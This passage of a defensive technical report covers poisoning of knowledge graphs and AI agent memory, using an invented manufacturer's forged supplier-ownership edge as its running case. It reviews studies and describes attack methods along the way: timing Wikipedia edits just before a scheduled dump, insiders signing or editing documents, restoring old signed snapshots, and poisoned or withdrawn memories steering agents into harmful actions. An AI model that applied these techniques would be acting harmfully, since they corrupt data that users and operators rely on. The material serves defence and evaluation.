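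Corrections also need a way around the delay. If the Merrowby edge has already reached the approved snapshot, the manufacturer can't wait another week to remove it. It has to issue a new approved version at once, without the edge or anything the system derived from it.

### How well Wikidata's editors catch false edits

Wikidata saves a new revision of an entry every time someone edits it, so researchers can see which edits were later undone. In 2017, iPhone users who asked for the national anthem of Bulgaria got the answer "Despacito", a pop song, because somebody had vandalised Bulgaria's Wikidata entry (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, 2025). A short delay before new edits were used would probably have prevented this, since such an edit is easy to recognise.

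Many false edits are not rolled back. In their *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2017) examined 82 million manual edits from October 2012 to June 2016. Editors with special rights had used the rollback tool on about 200,000 of them, and a manual check found that 86 percent of the rolled-back edits were vandalism. The researchers estimated that the tool had missed another 800,000 acts of vandalism. If so, it caught fewer than one in five. Some of the rest were probably removed in other ways, such as by someone correcting a value by hand, so the estimate doesn't mean that 800,000 false edits stayed in place.

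Software has become better at choosing which edits people should review. Trokhymovych and colleagues built a vandalism detector for Wikidata that turns each changed triple into text and scores it with a multilingual language model. A second program combines that score with details such as the age of the editor's account. They trained the detector on edits from 2021 to 2023, counting reverted edits as vandalism, and tested it on the last three months of that period. Reviewers would have to read 29 percent of edits to find 99 percent of the vandalism, compared with 55 percent under the system Wikidata was using. They would have to read about 9 percent to find 90 percent of it. The detector was not yet in use when the paper appeared and still needed testing with editors.

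Wikidata receives about 10 edits a second, so 29 percent of them would be about 250,000 a day. The 99 percent also covers only vandalism that somebody had noticed and undone, so a careful false edit that nobody questioned counted as good in both training and testing. The detector did about as well on 755 edits that an experienced editor judged separately, but one person can also miss careful false edits.

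The detector also ignored changes to qualifiers, such as the date that makes Merrowby look like the current owner, and to ranks, which an attacker could use to mark a false claim as preferred. Planted facts are usually additions, which had the lowest revert rate in the data, at 11 percent, compared with 29 percent for changes and 35 percent for removals. These rates are higher than for Wikidata as a whole because the researchers deliberately included extra reverted edits. Additions may be reverted less often because they are better or because editors check them less.

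Vandalism also lasted more than twice as long in non-English text as in English text, so a single delay for the whole graph would protect some parts much better than others.

Work on Freebase, a public graph that Google has since shut down, is a precedent for choosing the length of a delay. As Heindorf and colleagues describe, researchers labelled a fact as low quality if somebody deleted it within four weeks of its addition, or if somebody removed it and nobody restored it within four weeks. A manual check of 200 facts found the labels about 89 percent accurate. A graph's builder could similarly measure how long known false edges lasted and choose a delay that covers most of them. That delay would still be too short, because the measurement leaves out the false edges nobody has found yet, which last longest.

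### When a scheduled copy captures a false edit

A copy taken on a fixed schedule can preserve a false edit that lasted only minutes. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this on Wikipedia, which published complete copies of itself at regular intervals. The software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a particular article and edit it just beforehand. Editors might soon undo the change, but everyone who downloaded the copy would still get the false version. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned about 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents this way. They studied training data for language models, but a graph built from such copies would take in the same false facts.

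"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests copying Wikipedia articles in a random order, so that attackers can't easily guess when to make an edit, or holding edits back for a while so that editors can undo the bad ones first. Holding edits back is the same as reading from an approved snapshot after a delay.

Automatic tools now catch more crude vandalism. Wikipedia's Automoderator can undo edits with a high risk score without human review. This leaves less time for an obvious false edit to be copied, but it does little against an ordinary-looking edit that has to stay up for only a few minutes. AI systems also increasingly look up pages when a user asks a question. They retrieve a false edit only while it is live, whereas a graph built from a scheduled copy keeps it until the next import or longer.

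A builder who imports from Wikidata can avoid the timing problem by using Wikidata's revision history. For each entry, the software would take the newest revision that is at least a week old and that nobody has since undone. Wikidata keeps this history outside the graph that people can query. According to Massari and Peroni, a service for querying it has shut down, so the builder would have to process the revision files directly.

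## Removing a poisoned fact and everything derived from it

Suppose the Merrowby edge has been in the graph for 20 days when a clerk at the manufacturer finds out that it is false. The simplest repair is to roll back to the last snapshot taken before the forged notice arrived. At 10,000 changes a day, that discards 200,000 changes to remove one edge.

Some of the discarded changes would affect the supplier check. At 5 percent a year, about three of the 1,000 suppliers changed owner in those 20 days, and the rollback would restore their old owners, even where the new owner was Oskeld.

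To roll back the graph, maintainers need to know only when the first false edge arrived. The older snapshot predates everything the system derived from that edge, so nobody has to trace those derived facts. A rollback is therefore the better choice when an attacker has written thousands of edges or when the graph lacks usable provenance records. After a rollback, the manufacturer could reapply the later changes one source at a time, starting with the commercial register.

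### Removing one edge step by step

Selective removal keeps those later changes. For the Merrowby edge it would go as follows:

1. Find the bad write from its provenance record. The clerk should also check every other edge from the same publisher, since a forger may have planted several.
2. Follow the provenance links forward and take everything they reach out of service. This includes the inferred edge from Calder Trust to Tarnbrook, the merged description of Tarnbrook and Merrowby, the community summaries that mention them, cached answers, and the agent's own note that Tarnbrook passed.
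3. Keep what has independent support. Six genuine articles report that Merrowby buys castings from Tarnbrook, so that relationship stays. The Calder Trust edge has no other support and goes.
4. Recompute the rest. The language model writes the description again from the six genuine articles, and the software regroups the communities, because losing an edge can move a node from one to another.
5. Reopen the Oskeld edge if the false one had retired it.
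6. Test the result. The clerk reruns the Tarnbrook check, searches the graph's text for the forged claim, and asks some unrelated questions to see whether the repair removed anything it shouldn't have.

### Withdrawing first, and what a missing link costs

MemoRepair (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws derived content before repairing it because agents keep acting while the repair runs. It builds replacements from whatever is still valid, and releases a replacement only if it passes a set of checks and everything it depends on has been repaired too. Skipping the withdrawal step roughly halved the repair time, but all the affected content stayed in use until the repair finished.

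They also tested six existing memory systems by deleting, correcting or replacing a source and checking what remained. Between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of the affected content was still available, and at least 92 percent of the agents' later actions relied on invalid information. Graphiti, the only system built around a knowledge graph of dated facts, performed best.

MemoRepair left none of the affected content available, but this follows from its design and holds only if the software has recorded every link between an item and its sources. When the researchers dropped 1 percent of the links, 17.7 percent of the affected content stayed available, and when they dropped 5 percent, 61.8 percent did. One missing link hides every item beyond it from the repair. These results are about what one would expect if each item were at the end of a chain of 19 links, since 1 − 0.99¹⁹ is 0.17 and 1 − 0.95¹⁹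 is 0.62.

After a deletion, MemoRepair replaced 22.4 percent of the seemingly repairable items in one set of tasks and 5.1 percent in another, so most withdrawn content was never replaced. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these figures only to 24.6 and 5.5 percent.

Rebuilding also has to justify the computation it takes. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, tested this on hospital records, where a document might be withdrawn as misfiled or replaced by a new version. Repairing only the affected facts and summaries took a fifth to a tenth of the tokens needed to rebuild all of them. But including the tokens used to build the memory, every memory method used at least twice as many tokens as rereading the short records. With records of about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but rereading only the relevant sources used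 the fewest at every length. For a question as narrow as who owns Tarnbrook, the manufacturer might do better to have its agent read the register entry each time, which leaves fewer derived facts to clean up.

### Keeping what has other support

A false fact may also have shaped an agent's reasoning and answers. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes dependency-guided rollback, which repairs both the memory and the work based on it. As the agent runs, the software records which memories, tool results and earlier claims each step cites. After someone identifies the faulty memories, the software follows those citations forward to find the affected steps, excluding any that also cite an unaffected source. It deletes the faulty memories, sets aside derived ones that still contain the false content, and reruns only the affected steps that feed into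 the final answer.

The test used 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks. The memories were plain records, and the only graph was the one recording dependencies. Some of the faulty memories were poisoned, while others were outdated, belonged to a different user or had been garbled in summarising. In the table, "error returned" is the share of corrected cases that went wrong again when the agent answered the same question from the repaired memory.

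| Repair method | Answer corrected | Error returned | Good memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had read | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Erase all memories | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| The same, rerunning every step that can be rerun | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

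Dependency-guided rollback corrected the most answers, but the error returned in about a quarter of them. Rerunning more steps largely solved this but took four times as many model calls. Most recurrences came from outdated memories, where the error returned in 78.1 percent of corrected cases. In a second test of 50 tasks, all involving poisoned memories, the method corrected 68.0 percent of the answers, compared with 54.0 percent for the next best method, and the error returned in only 5.9 percent of the corrected answers.

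The support check keeps a step if even one unaffected source supports part of it. It kept 141 of the 143 derived memories in the main test, so that test provides little evidence of how well the method cleans up derived content. The check would also keep the false ownership claim if a second trade site had copied the forged notice, unless the software counted control domains instead of sources.

### Removing too little and removing too much

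Deleting a poisoned entry usually works. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the planted memory and searching again restored normal behaviour in more than 90 percent of affected cases at the first three difficulty levels. It is harder to find the poisoned entry without also picking out legitimate ones.

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, planted 30 false or harmful entries in an agent's memory and compared seven ways of cleaning it up. The memory was a database searched by keywords and text similarity, not a graph. Each method received the score

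2*EU* / (*E* + *U*) × *R*

where *E* is the share of the poison removed, *U* is the share of useful memories kept, and *R* measures how well the store resists the poison coming back. The fraction is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*, which is low if either one is low. Doing nothing scores 0 because *E* is 0, and wiping the memory scores 0 because *U* is 0. A method with *E* at 0.8, *U* at 0.9 and *R* at 0.75 would score about 0.64.

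The best-scoring method deleted every entry from an untrusted source. Software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. It was built to find injected commands and leaked secrets, and the planted entries were mostly plausible statements.

None of the methods that spared the good memories removed poison mixed into a genuine entry from a trusted source, because the same entry held both true and false content. memorywire's recovery tool is designed to set such entries aside for a person to review. The merged descriptions in GraphRAG and LightRAG create the same problem in a graph. Deleting by source also requires a precise source label, so the manufacturer would have to delete by publisher, not by loader. The test was small, and Munirathinam developed both memorywire and the benchmark.

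In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the opposite error, in which a cleanup destroys good memories. They planted harmful instructions in agents' memories through ordinary tasks, then gave each agent the same general request to clean up. Where the poison had been stored, the agents removed or neutralised it in 86.3 percent of cases, but every required good memory survived in only 62.5 percent. Both happened in 56.1 percent, so more than a third of the successful removals also lost at least one required memory.

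Two of the four memory systems were graph-like. One version of Mem0 links memories that mention the same entities, and A-MEM links related notes. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent removed the poison and kept the good memories, averaged over three language models. OpenClaw and Hermes are the programs that ran the agents.

| Memory system | With OpenClaw | With Hermes |
|---|---|---|
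| The program's own files | 68.0% | 45.2% |
| Mem0 | 62.1% | 51.3% |
| Mem0 with entity links | 60.4% | 40.8% |
| A-MEM | 90.1% | 31.4% |

A-MEM did best with one program and worst with the other, and entity links didn't help Mem0 with either. These results come from single runs, so small gaps mean little. But they are a reason to have ordinary software follow recorded links during a cleanup, instead of asking an agent to tidy its own memory.

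### Recovering the fact that the false one replaced

If the software overwrote the Oskeld edge, deleting the Merrowby edge leaves Tarnbrook without an owner. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) presents P-Mem, a graph memory that keeps every replaced value and links it to the value that replaced it. When someone withdraws the current value, the software follows the link back and makes the earlier value current again. Withdrawing the last three values, newest first, restores the one before them.

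In each of 140 test cases, one message gave an object a new location and a later one withdrew that change as an error without repeating the old location. P-Mem recovered the old location whenever it had recorded the error, but never when the researchers stopped it from keeping old values. Graphiti also keeps replaced facts, but it recovered none of the old locations because it has no operation for reopening those facts. Anyone building on Graphiti would have to add one.

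A withdrawal is itself a claim, and an attacker could forge one to bring back an outdated fact. The manufacturer should therefore accept withdrawals only from staff or from the source that made the original claim.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) restores the whole memory instead. It saves a snapshot of an agent's memory, a store of records rather than a graph, after every write. A user can then ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier version. The system picked exactly the right version 20.5 percent of the time on one set of long conversations. For a second set, the paper reports 33.4 percent in one place and 39.4 percent in another.

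Even so, restoring an old state helped. Three small models answered questions about the earlier state with F1 scores of 31 to 39 percent after a rollback, against 19 to 29 percent when they searched the unrestored memory. When the researchers only told the models to ignore everything later, the scores were below 3 percent. The manufacturer can avoid the selection problem by using the time in the provenance record to choose the snapshot. It should keep all later versions after a rollback, which ChronoMem discards, because investigators need them.

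### Withdrawn facts that the system still returns

Many systems keep a withdrawn fact but mark it invalid, which preserves the history. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether agents stop using facts marked this way. They gave five memory systems an old policy that allowed a harmful action, such as deleting audit logs or exporting personal data, and a new one that forbade it. Three of the systems build graphs (Graphiti, Zep and cognee) and two do not (langmem and the standard version of Mem0).

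Graphiti, with its default settings, returned the withdrawn policy every time and ranked it above the replacement. Mem0 did the same when the researchers turned off one of its default filters. The withdrawn policies may have ranked higher because they used more absolute wording. Across nine language models, agents took the harmful action in 43.1 percent of trials on these two systems.

| Defence | Harmful actions |
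|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Tell the model to disregard replaced facts | 37.2% |
| Block actions that conflict with current policy | 18.1% |
| Exclude facts marked as withdrawn from the search | 0% |

The instruction did little because the model received two policies with no indication of which was current. The filter works only if the system has marked the fact and passes the mark to the application. Zep marked withdrawn policies but did not pass the marks on. When Shen and colleagues supplied the new policies as ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old one in only 4 of 9 scenarios and Zep in 6. Mem0, langmem and cognee marked none.

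Filtering also hides any correct fact that a false contradiction has retired. The manufacturer should still apply the filter, but keep a log of retirements and have someone review any that affect who owns a supplier.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard that looks for contradictory facts and withholds the older one. An early version treated the fact ranked lower in the search results as the older one. On a system that exposed no dates, it withheld the current policy every time and raised the rate of harmful actions from 0 to 100 percent. When the final version can't determine which fact is older, it keeps both and reports a conflict.

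### Copies in the model's cache

A language model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to process the text again at each step. If an application deletes part of a conversation but keeps using the same cache, the model still responds to the deleted part.

*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) showed that content left in a model's cache after its removal from the conversation can change what an agent does. An agent read material naming an unauthorised recipient, and the application then rejected that step and removed it from the conversation. The agent's next task was to send a sensitive file to an approved address. In 25 of 63 test cells, it sent the file to the unauthorised recipient, although that name appeared nowhere in the text the application supplied. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining conversation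 prevented all 25 failures. Of the seven open-weight models tested, two failed in all nine of their cells and three in none. The fault also appeared when the researchers used the rollback feature of LangGraph, a common framework for building agents.

The test did not involve a knowledge graph, but an agent session that had read the Merrowby edge could carry it forward in the same way. After a repair, the manufacturer should end any session that was open while the edge was in the graph. Caches that reuse results only for text in the current request avoid this problem, though a new request that repeated the old text would still contain the false fact.

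### Attackers who restore an old version

An attacker can also roll the graph back to a poisoned snapshot. Suppose the manufacturer numbers its daily snapshots, the forged edge entered in version 301, and version 321 is the repaired graph. Someone who controls the storage could replace version 321 with version 310, which still contains the forged edge. The signature would be valid because the manufacturer did sign version 310. Chaining the snapshots together doesn't help either, since version 310 contains no record of later versions.

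The usual defence is a counter that can only go up, kept in tamper-resistant hardware. Software accepts a version only if its number matches the counter, so an older version such as 310 fails. But this also blocks honest rollbacks. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, solve this by recording each rollback as a new version. To return to version 300, the manufacturer would republish it as version 322 and log who ordered the change and why.

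The Rebound system also permanently marks versions that nobody may restore, such as 301 to 320 here. The history, markers and log feed into a single signed root hash tied to the counter. If the list of permitted versions were signed separately, an attacker could supply an old copy in which version 310 was still allowed.

Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on software releases, not on knowledge graphs. It added less than a second to the build time of simple projects and less than 5 percent to that of complex ones. An authorised insider can still order a harmful rollback but can't erase the record of it.

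An attacker without any authority could still try to provoke a rollback by planting a crude false edge for staff to find, hoping that a 20-day rollback would also remove a true edge linking Oskeld to another supplier. Before any rollback, the clerk should compare the two versions and review the ownership edges that would disappear (about three).

### Decisions already made

Repairing the graph doesn't reverse actions the agent took because of the false edge. Wang and colleagues and Su and colleagues both say their systems can't undo such outside effects. If the agent approved Tarnbrook, the manufacturer may have signed a contract, paid for castings and passed the approval on to a customer. Each of these needs its own remedy, such as cancelling an order or asking for a refund, and some payments may not be recoverable.

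At 1,000 applications a year, the agent made about 55 decisions in the 20 days. If the logs show what the agent retrieved for each decision, the manufacturer could check only the decisions for which it retrieved the Merrowby edge. Rerunning all 55 on the repaired graph is safer, because a false edge can also push a true record out of the search results, and the log would then show nothing suspicious. A person can review any decision that comes out differently. The manufacturer also has to warn anyone who imported its graph in that period, since their copies still contain the edge.

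## How the three controls work together, and what they cost

The clerk can make these repairs only if the manufacturer was already keeping the right records when the forged notice arrived. Corroboration and version comparison also depend on those records, so the records need protection too.

### What each control needs from the others

A corroboration rule counts sources, so it depends on knowing which source made each statement. Pandey and colleagues tested this by switching off parts of their certifier one at a time, in a simulation where the attacker controlled one source. The complete certifier approved no wrong payment. Without the check that a statement came from its named source, the attacker could invent sources. Without the limit of one vote per control domain, copies of one statement were enough for approval. Removing the transaction identifier let the attacker use an amount from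 another transaction, and removing the list of required sources made a single source sufficient for approval.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) builds this dependency into a definition of independence for claims that AI agents store. Software follows each claim's provenance links back to the original sources that the system's policy accepts. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the sets of sources behind two claims, the claims are independent only if

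*R*₁ ≠ ∅, *R*₂ ≠ ∅ and *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ = ∅

Two claims can corroborate each other only if each has at least one recorded origin and they have none in common. But if one source copied the other and nobody recorded it, their claims will still look independent.

Selective removal follows the same links in the other direction, from a bad source to everything that depends on it. In the MemoRepair tests, losing 1 percent of the links left 17.7 percent of the affected content in use.

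Comparing versions requires a clean earlier version, because a delta lists only what changed after it. It also requires corroboration, because a delta can't show whether a change is true. Provenance records benefit from signed snapshots, because signatures on individual edges can't reveal that an edge was deleted.

These dependencies suggest an order for adopting the controls. Provenance has to come first, because adding a record to an old edge requires finding the edge's source again. The manufacturer should then audit the graph, take its first signed snapshot and start requiring corroboration.

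### The Merrowby edge under three attackers

Suppose the manufacturer accepts ownership edges only from listed sources with valid signatures. It requires sources in two control domains to confirm any new owner, and each week a clerk checks the ownership changes between snapshots against outside sources.

An outsider who posts the forged notice fails at admission if *Foundry Trade Wire* isn't on the list. If it is, the edge enters the graph, but there is no second source to satisfy the corroboration rule, so Tarnbrook's application goes to the clerk. The outsider's best option is to corrupt a listed source, such as the register. The signature and the list then offer no protection, and the manufacturer is protected only if the auditor's record disagrees.

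An insider who holds the signing key for the software that loads the register file can sign a false edge that cites the register, and the edge will pass admission. If the same software also loads audit filings, the insider can forge the second statement too, and the corroboration rule will count two domains where there is one. If the auditor signs its own filings, the insider can't supply the second statement, and the edge fails corroboration. The delta will also list the new owner, and a clerk who looks up Tarnbrook in the register itself will find that the owner is Oskeld. This check works only if the insider and the clerk are different people.

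The hardest case is a false edge that an attacker planted before the controls began. When the manufacturer adopted provenance records, it may have given every old edge a signed record reading "imported before June". The first snapshot contains the false edge, so no later delta lists it. The corroboration rule doesn't apply to it because the owner isn't new, and extending the rule to old edges would delay most honest suppliers.

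### RAGShield: the same attackers, tested on documents

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, tested similar attackers against a system that answers questions from documents, designed for US government services such as taxes and benefits. The system has no knowledge graph, so the results apply to knowledge graphs only by analogy.

Each document carries a hash, a source, a trust level, a time and a signature. Software strips out invisible text before hashing and rejects any document that has no valid signature. It ranks the remaining documents by

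similarity × trust^*α*

Trust is 1.0 for sources such as the US Code, 0.8 for agency publications, 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unknown sources. With *α* at 1, as in the test, a public comment can't score above 0.3 however closely it matches the question. That is a much larger penalty than Aegis applied to untrusted memories by default. But an agency publication only has to be 25 percent more similar to the question than the US Code to outrank it.

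RAGShield also checks new documents for signs of an insider attack. It flags a document that covers the same subject as an authoritative one without being nearly identical, resembles few existing documents, or is unusually far from the typical text on its topic. All three checks compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, and not the claims themselves.

The test used 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table gives attack success rates.

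| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | Signatures and insider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned document | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible text in a document | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence and adds fake supporting documents | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | Not reported | Not reported | 17.5% |

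Signatures stopped every outsider and made no difference against insiders. Each result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9 percent. The insider checks also scored zero in the first five rows without signatures, so signatures added no measurable benefit in this test. The argument for using signatures is that a forger can't get around them by writing better text.

In the last row, the insider replaced 20 existing passages and changed one number in each, such as 1788 to 1789. RAGShield checks only new documents, so it never examined the edited passages, which were also nearly identical to the originals (average similarity 0.996). Patil suggests recording a hash of every document at the start and requiring a new signature for any change, but did not test this. Comparing hashes would show that a passage had changed, though somebody would still have to find out which date was right.

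Patil also poisoned part of the collection before switching RAGShield on. With 2 percent of the collection poisoned, no attack succeeded. With 5 percent poisoned (11 documents), 5.7 percent of attacks succeeded, and with 10 to 20 percent poisoned, the success rate levelled off at 12.9 percent. The sample was small, so the result at 2 percent is compatible with a true success rate of up to 5.2 percent and doesn't establish 2 percent as a safe limit.

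For attackers who can't forge signatures, Patil gives a bound on attack success when a fraction *p* of the documents has valid signatures:

attack success with signatures ≤ (1 − *p*) × attack success without them

If 90 percent of the documents are signed and the undefended rate is 13 percent, the bound is 1.3 percent. If all are signed, it is zero.

The bound is convincing at *p* = 1 but less so below it. By the proof's reasoning, poison can enter only through the unsigned documents, so attack success shrinks in proportion to their number. The proportional relationship would hold if the attacked questions were spread evenly over the collection, but an attacker interested only in Tarnbrook needs just one unsigned document about it. The manufacturer should therefore aim to have every ownership edge signed, even if much of the rest of the graph is not.

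Several features of the test make RAGShield look better than it might in use. The undefended attacks succeeded only 8 to 13 percent of the time, far less often than in most other studies. The software simulated its signatures with a shared secret key, so the test did not exercise a real system for issuing and protecting keys. Patil judged the effect on answers from ten scenarios instead of running a deployed language model. The results did not change when Patil varied the checks' thresholds widely, which may mean that the defence is robust or that the attacks were easy to spot. The reported false alarm rate of zero seems to be based on questions, not genuine new documents. A real change in the tax rules could trigger the first insider check, which looks for documents that cover the same subject as existing ones in different words.

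A graph would add another problem, the merged descriptions that carried false claims past the filter in He's thesis.

### Read-only access

Some graphs are exposed because the agent's database connection can write as well as read. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend giving the agent a read-only role, which the Neo4j database already supports and which usually takes one configuration change. This causes no false alarms and works the same way whatever model the agent uses. It is the only defence they considered that closes the direct write route completely.

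It leaves the other routes open, so false facts can still arrive through the import software, an administrator's account or a supplier's file. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues judged from public documentation that someone with access to a company's build system could upload a false index to Sourcegraph, a code-search product, and that Sourcegraph's AI assistant would then treat the index as authoritative. They did not try this attack.

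An agent with graph memory has to write to the graph, so its builder can't simply remove its write permission. The agent could instead submit proposed edges to separate software that checks them before adding them, but setting this up takes more than a configuration change.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also tried asking the model whether an attacker could have planted a specific node. In trials where the model had used real tools, this exposed the false node 97 to 100 percent of the time on three models. But someone has to suspect the right node first, because general requests for scepticism didn't help.

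### Repairing the retrieved edges without knowing their origin

*Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) presents HoG-GRAG, which looks for breaks in a chain of reasoning and does not use provenance. It splits a question into steps, such as "who owns Tarnbrook?" and "who owns that company?", and a small language model answers each step from the retrieved edges. If a step has no answer or more than one, HoG-GRAG flags the question as possibly poisoned.

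To repair the evidence, the software takes the first candidate answer and the edges that support it, and sets the other candidates aside. If the retrieved edges contain no answer, it searches the whole graph. If a later step reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another candidate. The answering model then reads only the edges that support the completed chain.

The test used 300 poisoned questions for each combination of system and question set. The systems had answered all of them correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards, so without a defence they would get none right.

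| System and questions | Poisoned questions flagged | Answers restored, of those flagged | Answers restored, of all poisoned | Clean questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, MuSiQue | 82.7% | 72.6% | 60.0% | 7.7% |
| GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 79.7% | 84.5% | 67.3% | 6.3% |
| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 77.3% | 69.8% | 54.0% | 9.3% |
| LightRAG, HotpotQA | 70.7% | 61.3% | 43.3% | 8.0% |

The paper describes the third column as the share of poisoned questions restored, but its percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions only if they are shares of flagged questions. The fourth column is calculated on that basis. The defence therefore restored between 43 and 67 percent of the answers the attack had spoiled. On clean questions, 97.7 to 99 percent of answers stayed correct, and the repair needed three to four extra model calls per question on average. Rewording the question or letting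 the model use its own knowledge left attack success above 90 percent on the same systems.

The repair assumes that attackers add false edges and leave the true ones in place. In one failure, the retrieved edges contained only the false answer to the last step, so the chain looked sound and the software flagged nothing. The test covered only two-step questions that the datasets had already split into steps, so it doesn't show what happens when the software splits a question badly.

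HoG-GRAG would flag the question if the manufacturer's graph held both owners of Tarnbrook, but not if the graph had deleted the Oskeld edge when the false one arrived. The repair might still choose Merrowby, because Merrowby also has owners and the chain would end at a plausible one. The flag is more useful to the manufacturer than the repair, since it could send the case to the clerk. It doesn't need provenance, so it could also catch an edge that an attacker planted before the manufacturer kept any records.

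### What the controls cost

The table lists the main costs, including figures from earlier sections. Most of the estimates are for the invented manufacturer, with 10 million edges, 10,000 changes a day and 1,000 suppliers to screen each year. The storage estimate for provenance is based on the size of RAGShield's record, about 384 bytes per document.

| Cost | Provenance records and a source list | Two control domains | Daily snapshots |
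|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | About 3.8 GB (estimated) | Very little beyond the provenance records (estimated) | 1.09 copies of the graph for 90 versions (estimated); 44 MB against 421 MB for full copies of a test graph (measured) |
| Delay | Under 1 ms to sign or check a record (measured) | Five model calls per payment instead of one (measured) | 39 to 53 seconds to restore 48,000 triples (measured) |
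| True facts withheld | Few if listed sources hold the answers; nearly all if they don't (measured) | 75% of sanctioned entities lack a second source (measured); about 37 new owners a year (estimated) | None, unless the agent reads an older version |
| Staff time | Maintaining the list and the keys (no figure) | 12 hours a year for new owners, 250 for all suppliers (estimated) | One ownership change a week to check (estimated) |
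| Loss of freshness | New facts wait for a listed source (no figure) | New owners wait for a second source, perhaps for months (estimated) | 0.7% of the graph out of date with a seven-day delay (estimated) |

Storage and computing needs are small in every column. The main burdens are the true facts that the system holds back and the time people spend on them. Both depend on the share of facts the rule covers.

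The staff work also overlaps. The 37 new owners that lack a second source are among the 50 or so ownership changes in the weekly deltas each year, so one check by the clerk serves both controls. At 20 minutes each, 50 checks take about 17 hours a year.

The table leaves out the work of keeping the metadata up to date. Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso (2026) warn in *Cost-Effective Quality Evaluation for Evolving Knowledge Graphs* that detailed provenance and dates may shift work from checking facts to maintaining the data about them. For example, a corporate acquisition changes subsidiaries, executives and stock identifiers all at once, and maintainers with a fixed budget have to decide which to check immediately and which to leave. If they misjudge how fast a kind of fact changes, they either let it go stale or waste effort rechecking it. The paper describes these problems but does not measure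 them.

### Auditing the starting graph

The costs so far don't include finding edges that an attacker planted before the controls began. People usually check a large graph by verifying a sample of its facts to estimate its accuracy. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) reduced the human effort by sampling facts in clusters, so that a checker who has identified one company can verify several facts about it. Their best methods took up to 60 percent less effort than the baselines on a fixed graph and up to 80 percent less on a changing one, with no loss in the quality of the estimate. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) cut the effort by 11 to 54 percent by using language models' predictions to group similar facts before sampling. Their method doesn't require the predictions to be correct.

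Both methods estimate a graph's overall accuracy, which is a different task from finding one false edge. Estimating an accuracy of about 95 percent to within two percentage points takes a simple random sample of roughly 450 edges. The chance that such a sample from 10 million edges includes the Merrowby edge is about 1 in 22,000. If that were the only false edge, the graph would be 99.99999 percent accurate, and the agent would still approve Tarnbrook.

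The manufacturer would do better to check every supplier-ownership edge, the one kind that matters. Verifying the owners of 1,000 suppliers at 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work.

A language model could do part of this. In *AutoPKG* (2026), a model's judgements about facts in a product catalogue agreed with those of human annotators on 86.7 percent of a sample, and by the paper's estimate, using the model saved about 2,560 hours of annotation. At that rate of agreement, a model and a clerk would disagree on about 130 of the 1,000 owners. The errors in that catalogue were ordinary, not planted, and a model that checked Tarnbrook on the open web could be misled by the forged notice.

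If a language model extracted the graph from text, another option is to rebuild it from its sources. The graph in *BizSage* (2026), which covers business research published since the 1920s, cost about $7,300 in model fees to build, and adding new papers later costs little. The cheapest model can be a poor choice, because a small one extracted facts unreliably and its errors multiplied as the software merged nodes. A rebuild removes edges that somebody wrote straight into the database, but it doesn't remove the Merrowby edge if the forged notice is still among the saved articles.

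### What official guidance asks for

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends measures closely related to all three controls. It covers data used to train and run AI systems but doesn't address knowledge graphs specifically.

On provenance, the guidance asks organisations to trace where data came from and keep a signed, append-only record of every change, so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed. The person who makes a revision should sign it. This would expose the insider in RAGShield's last test, since each of the 20 edits would need a signature. The guidance notes that signed metadata about a file's origin doesn't by itself show that the content is true.

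For copies of public sites such as Wikipedia, it recommends using only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. It also endorses Carlini and colleagues' proposals to randomise the copying order and delay edits, but acknowledges that these work only if reviewers can recognise a bad edit.

Its advice on corroboration is weaker. For data collected across the web, it suggests trusting an item only when the item appears on many websites, since an attacker would have to poison many of them. That makes poisoning harder, but the test counts websites instead of control domains, so an item reprinted on enough sites would pass.

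The guidance also suggests that gradual changes in an AI system's behaviour probably reflect natural drift, while abrupt ones point to an attacker. That may help detect large-scale poisoning, but a single false edge about one supplier would hardly change any overall measure of performance.

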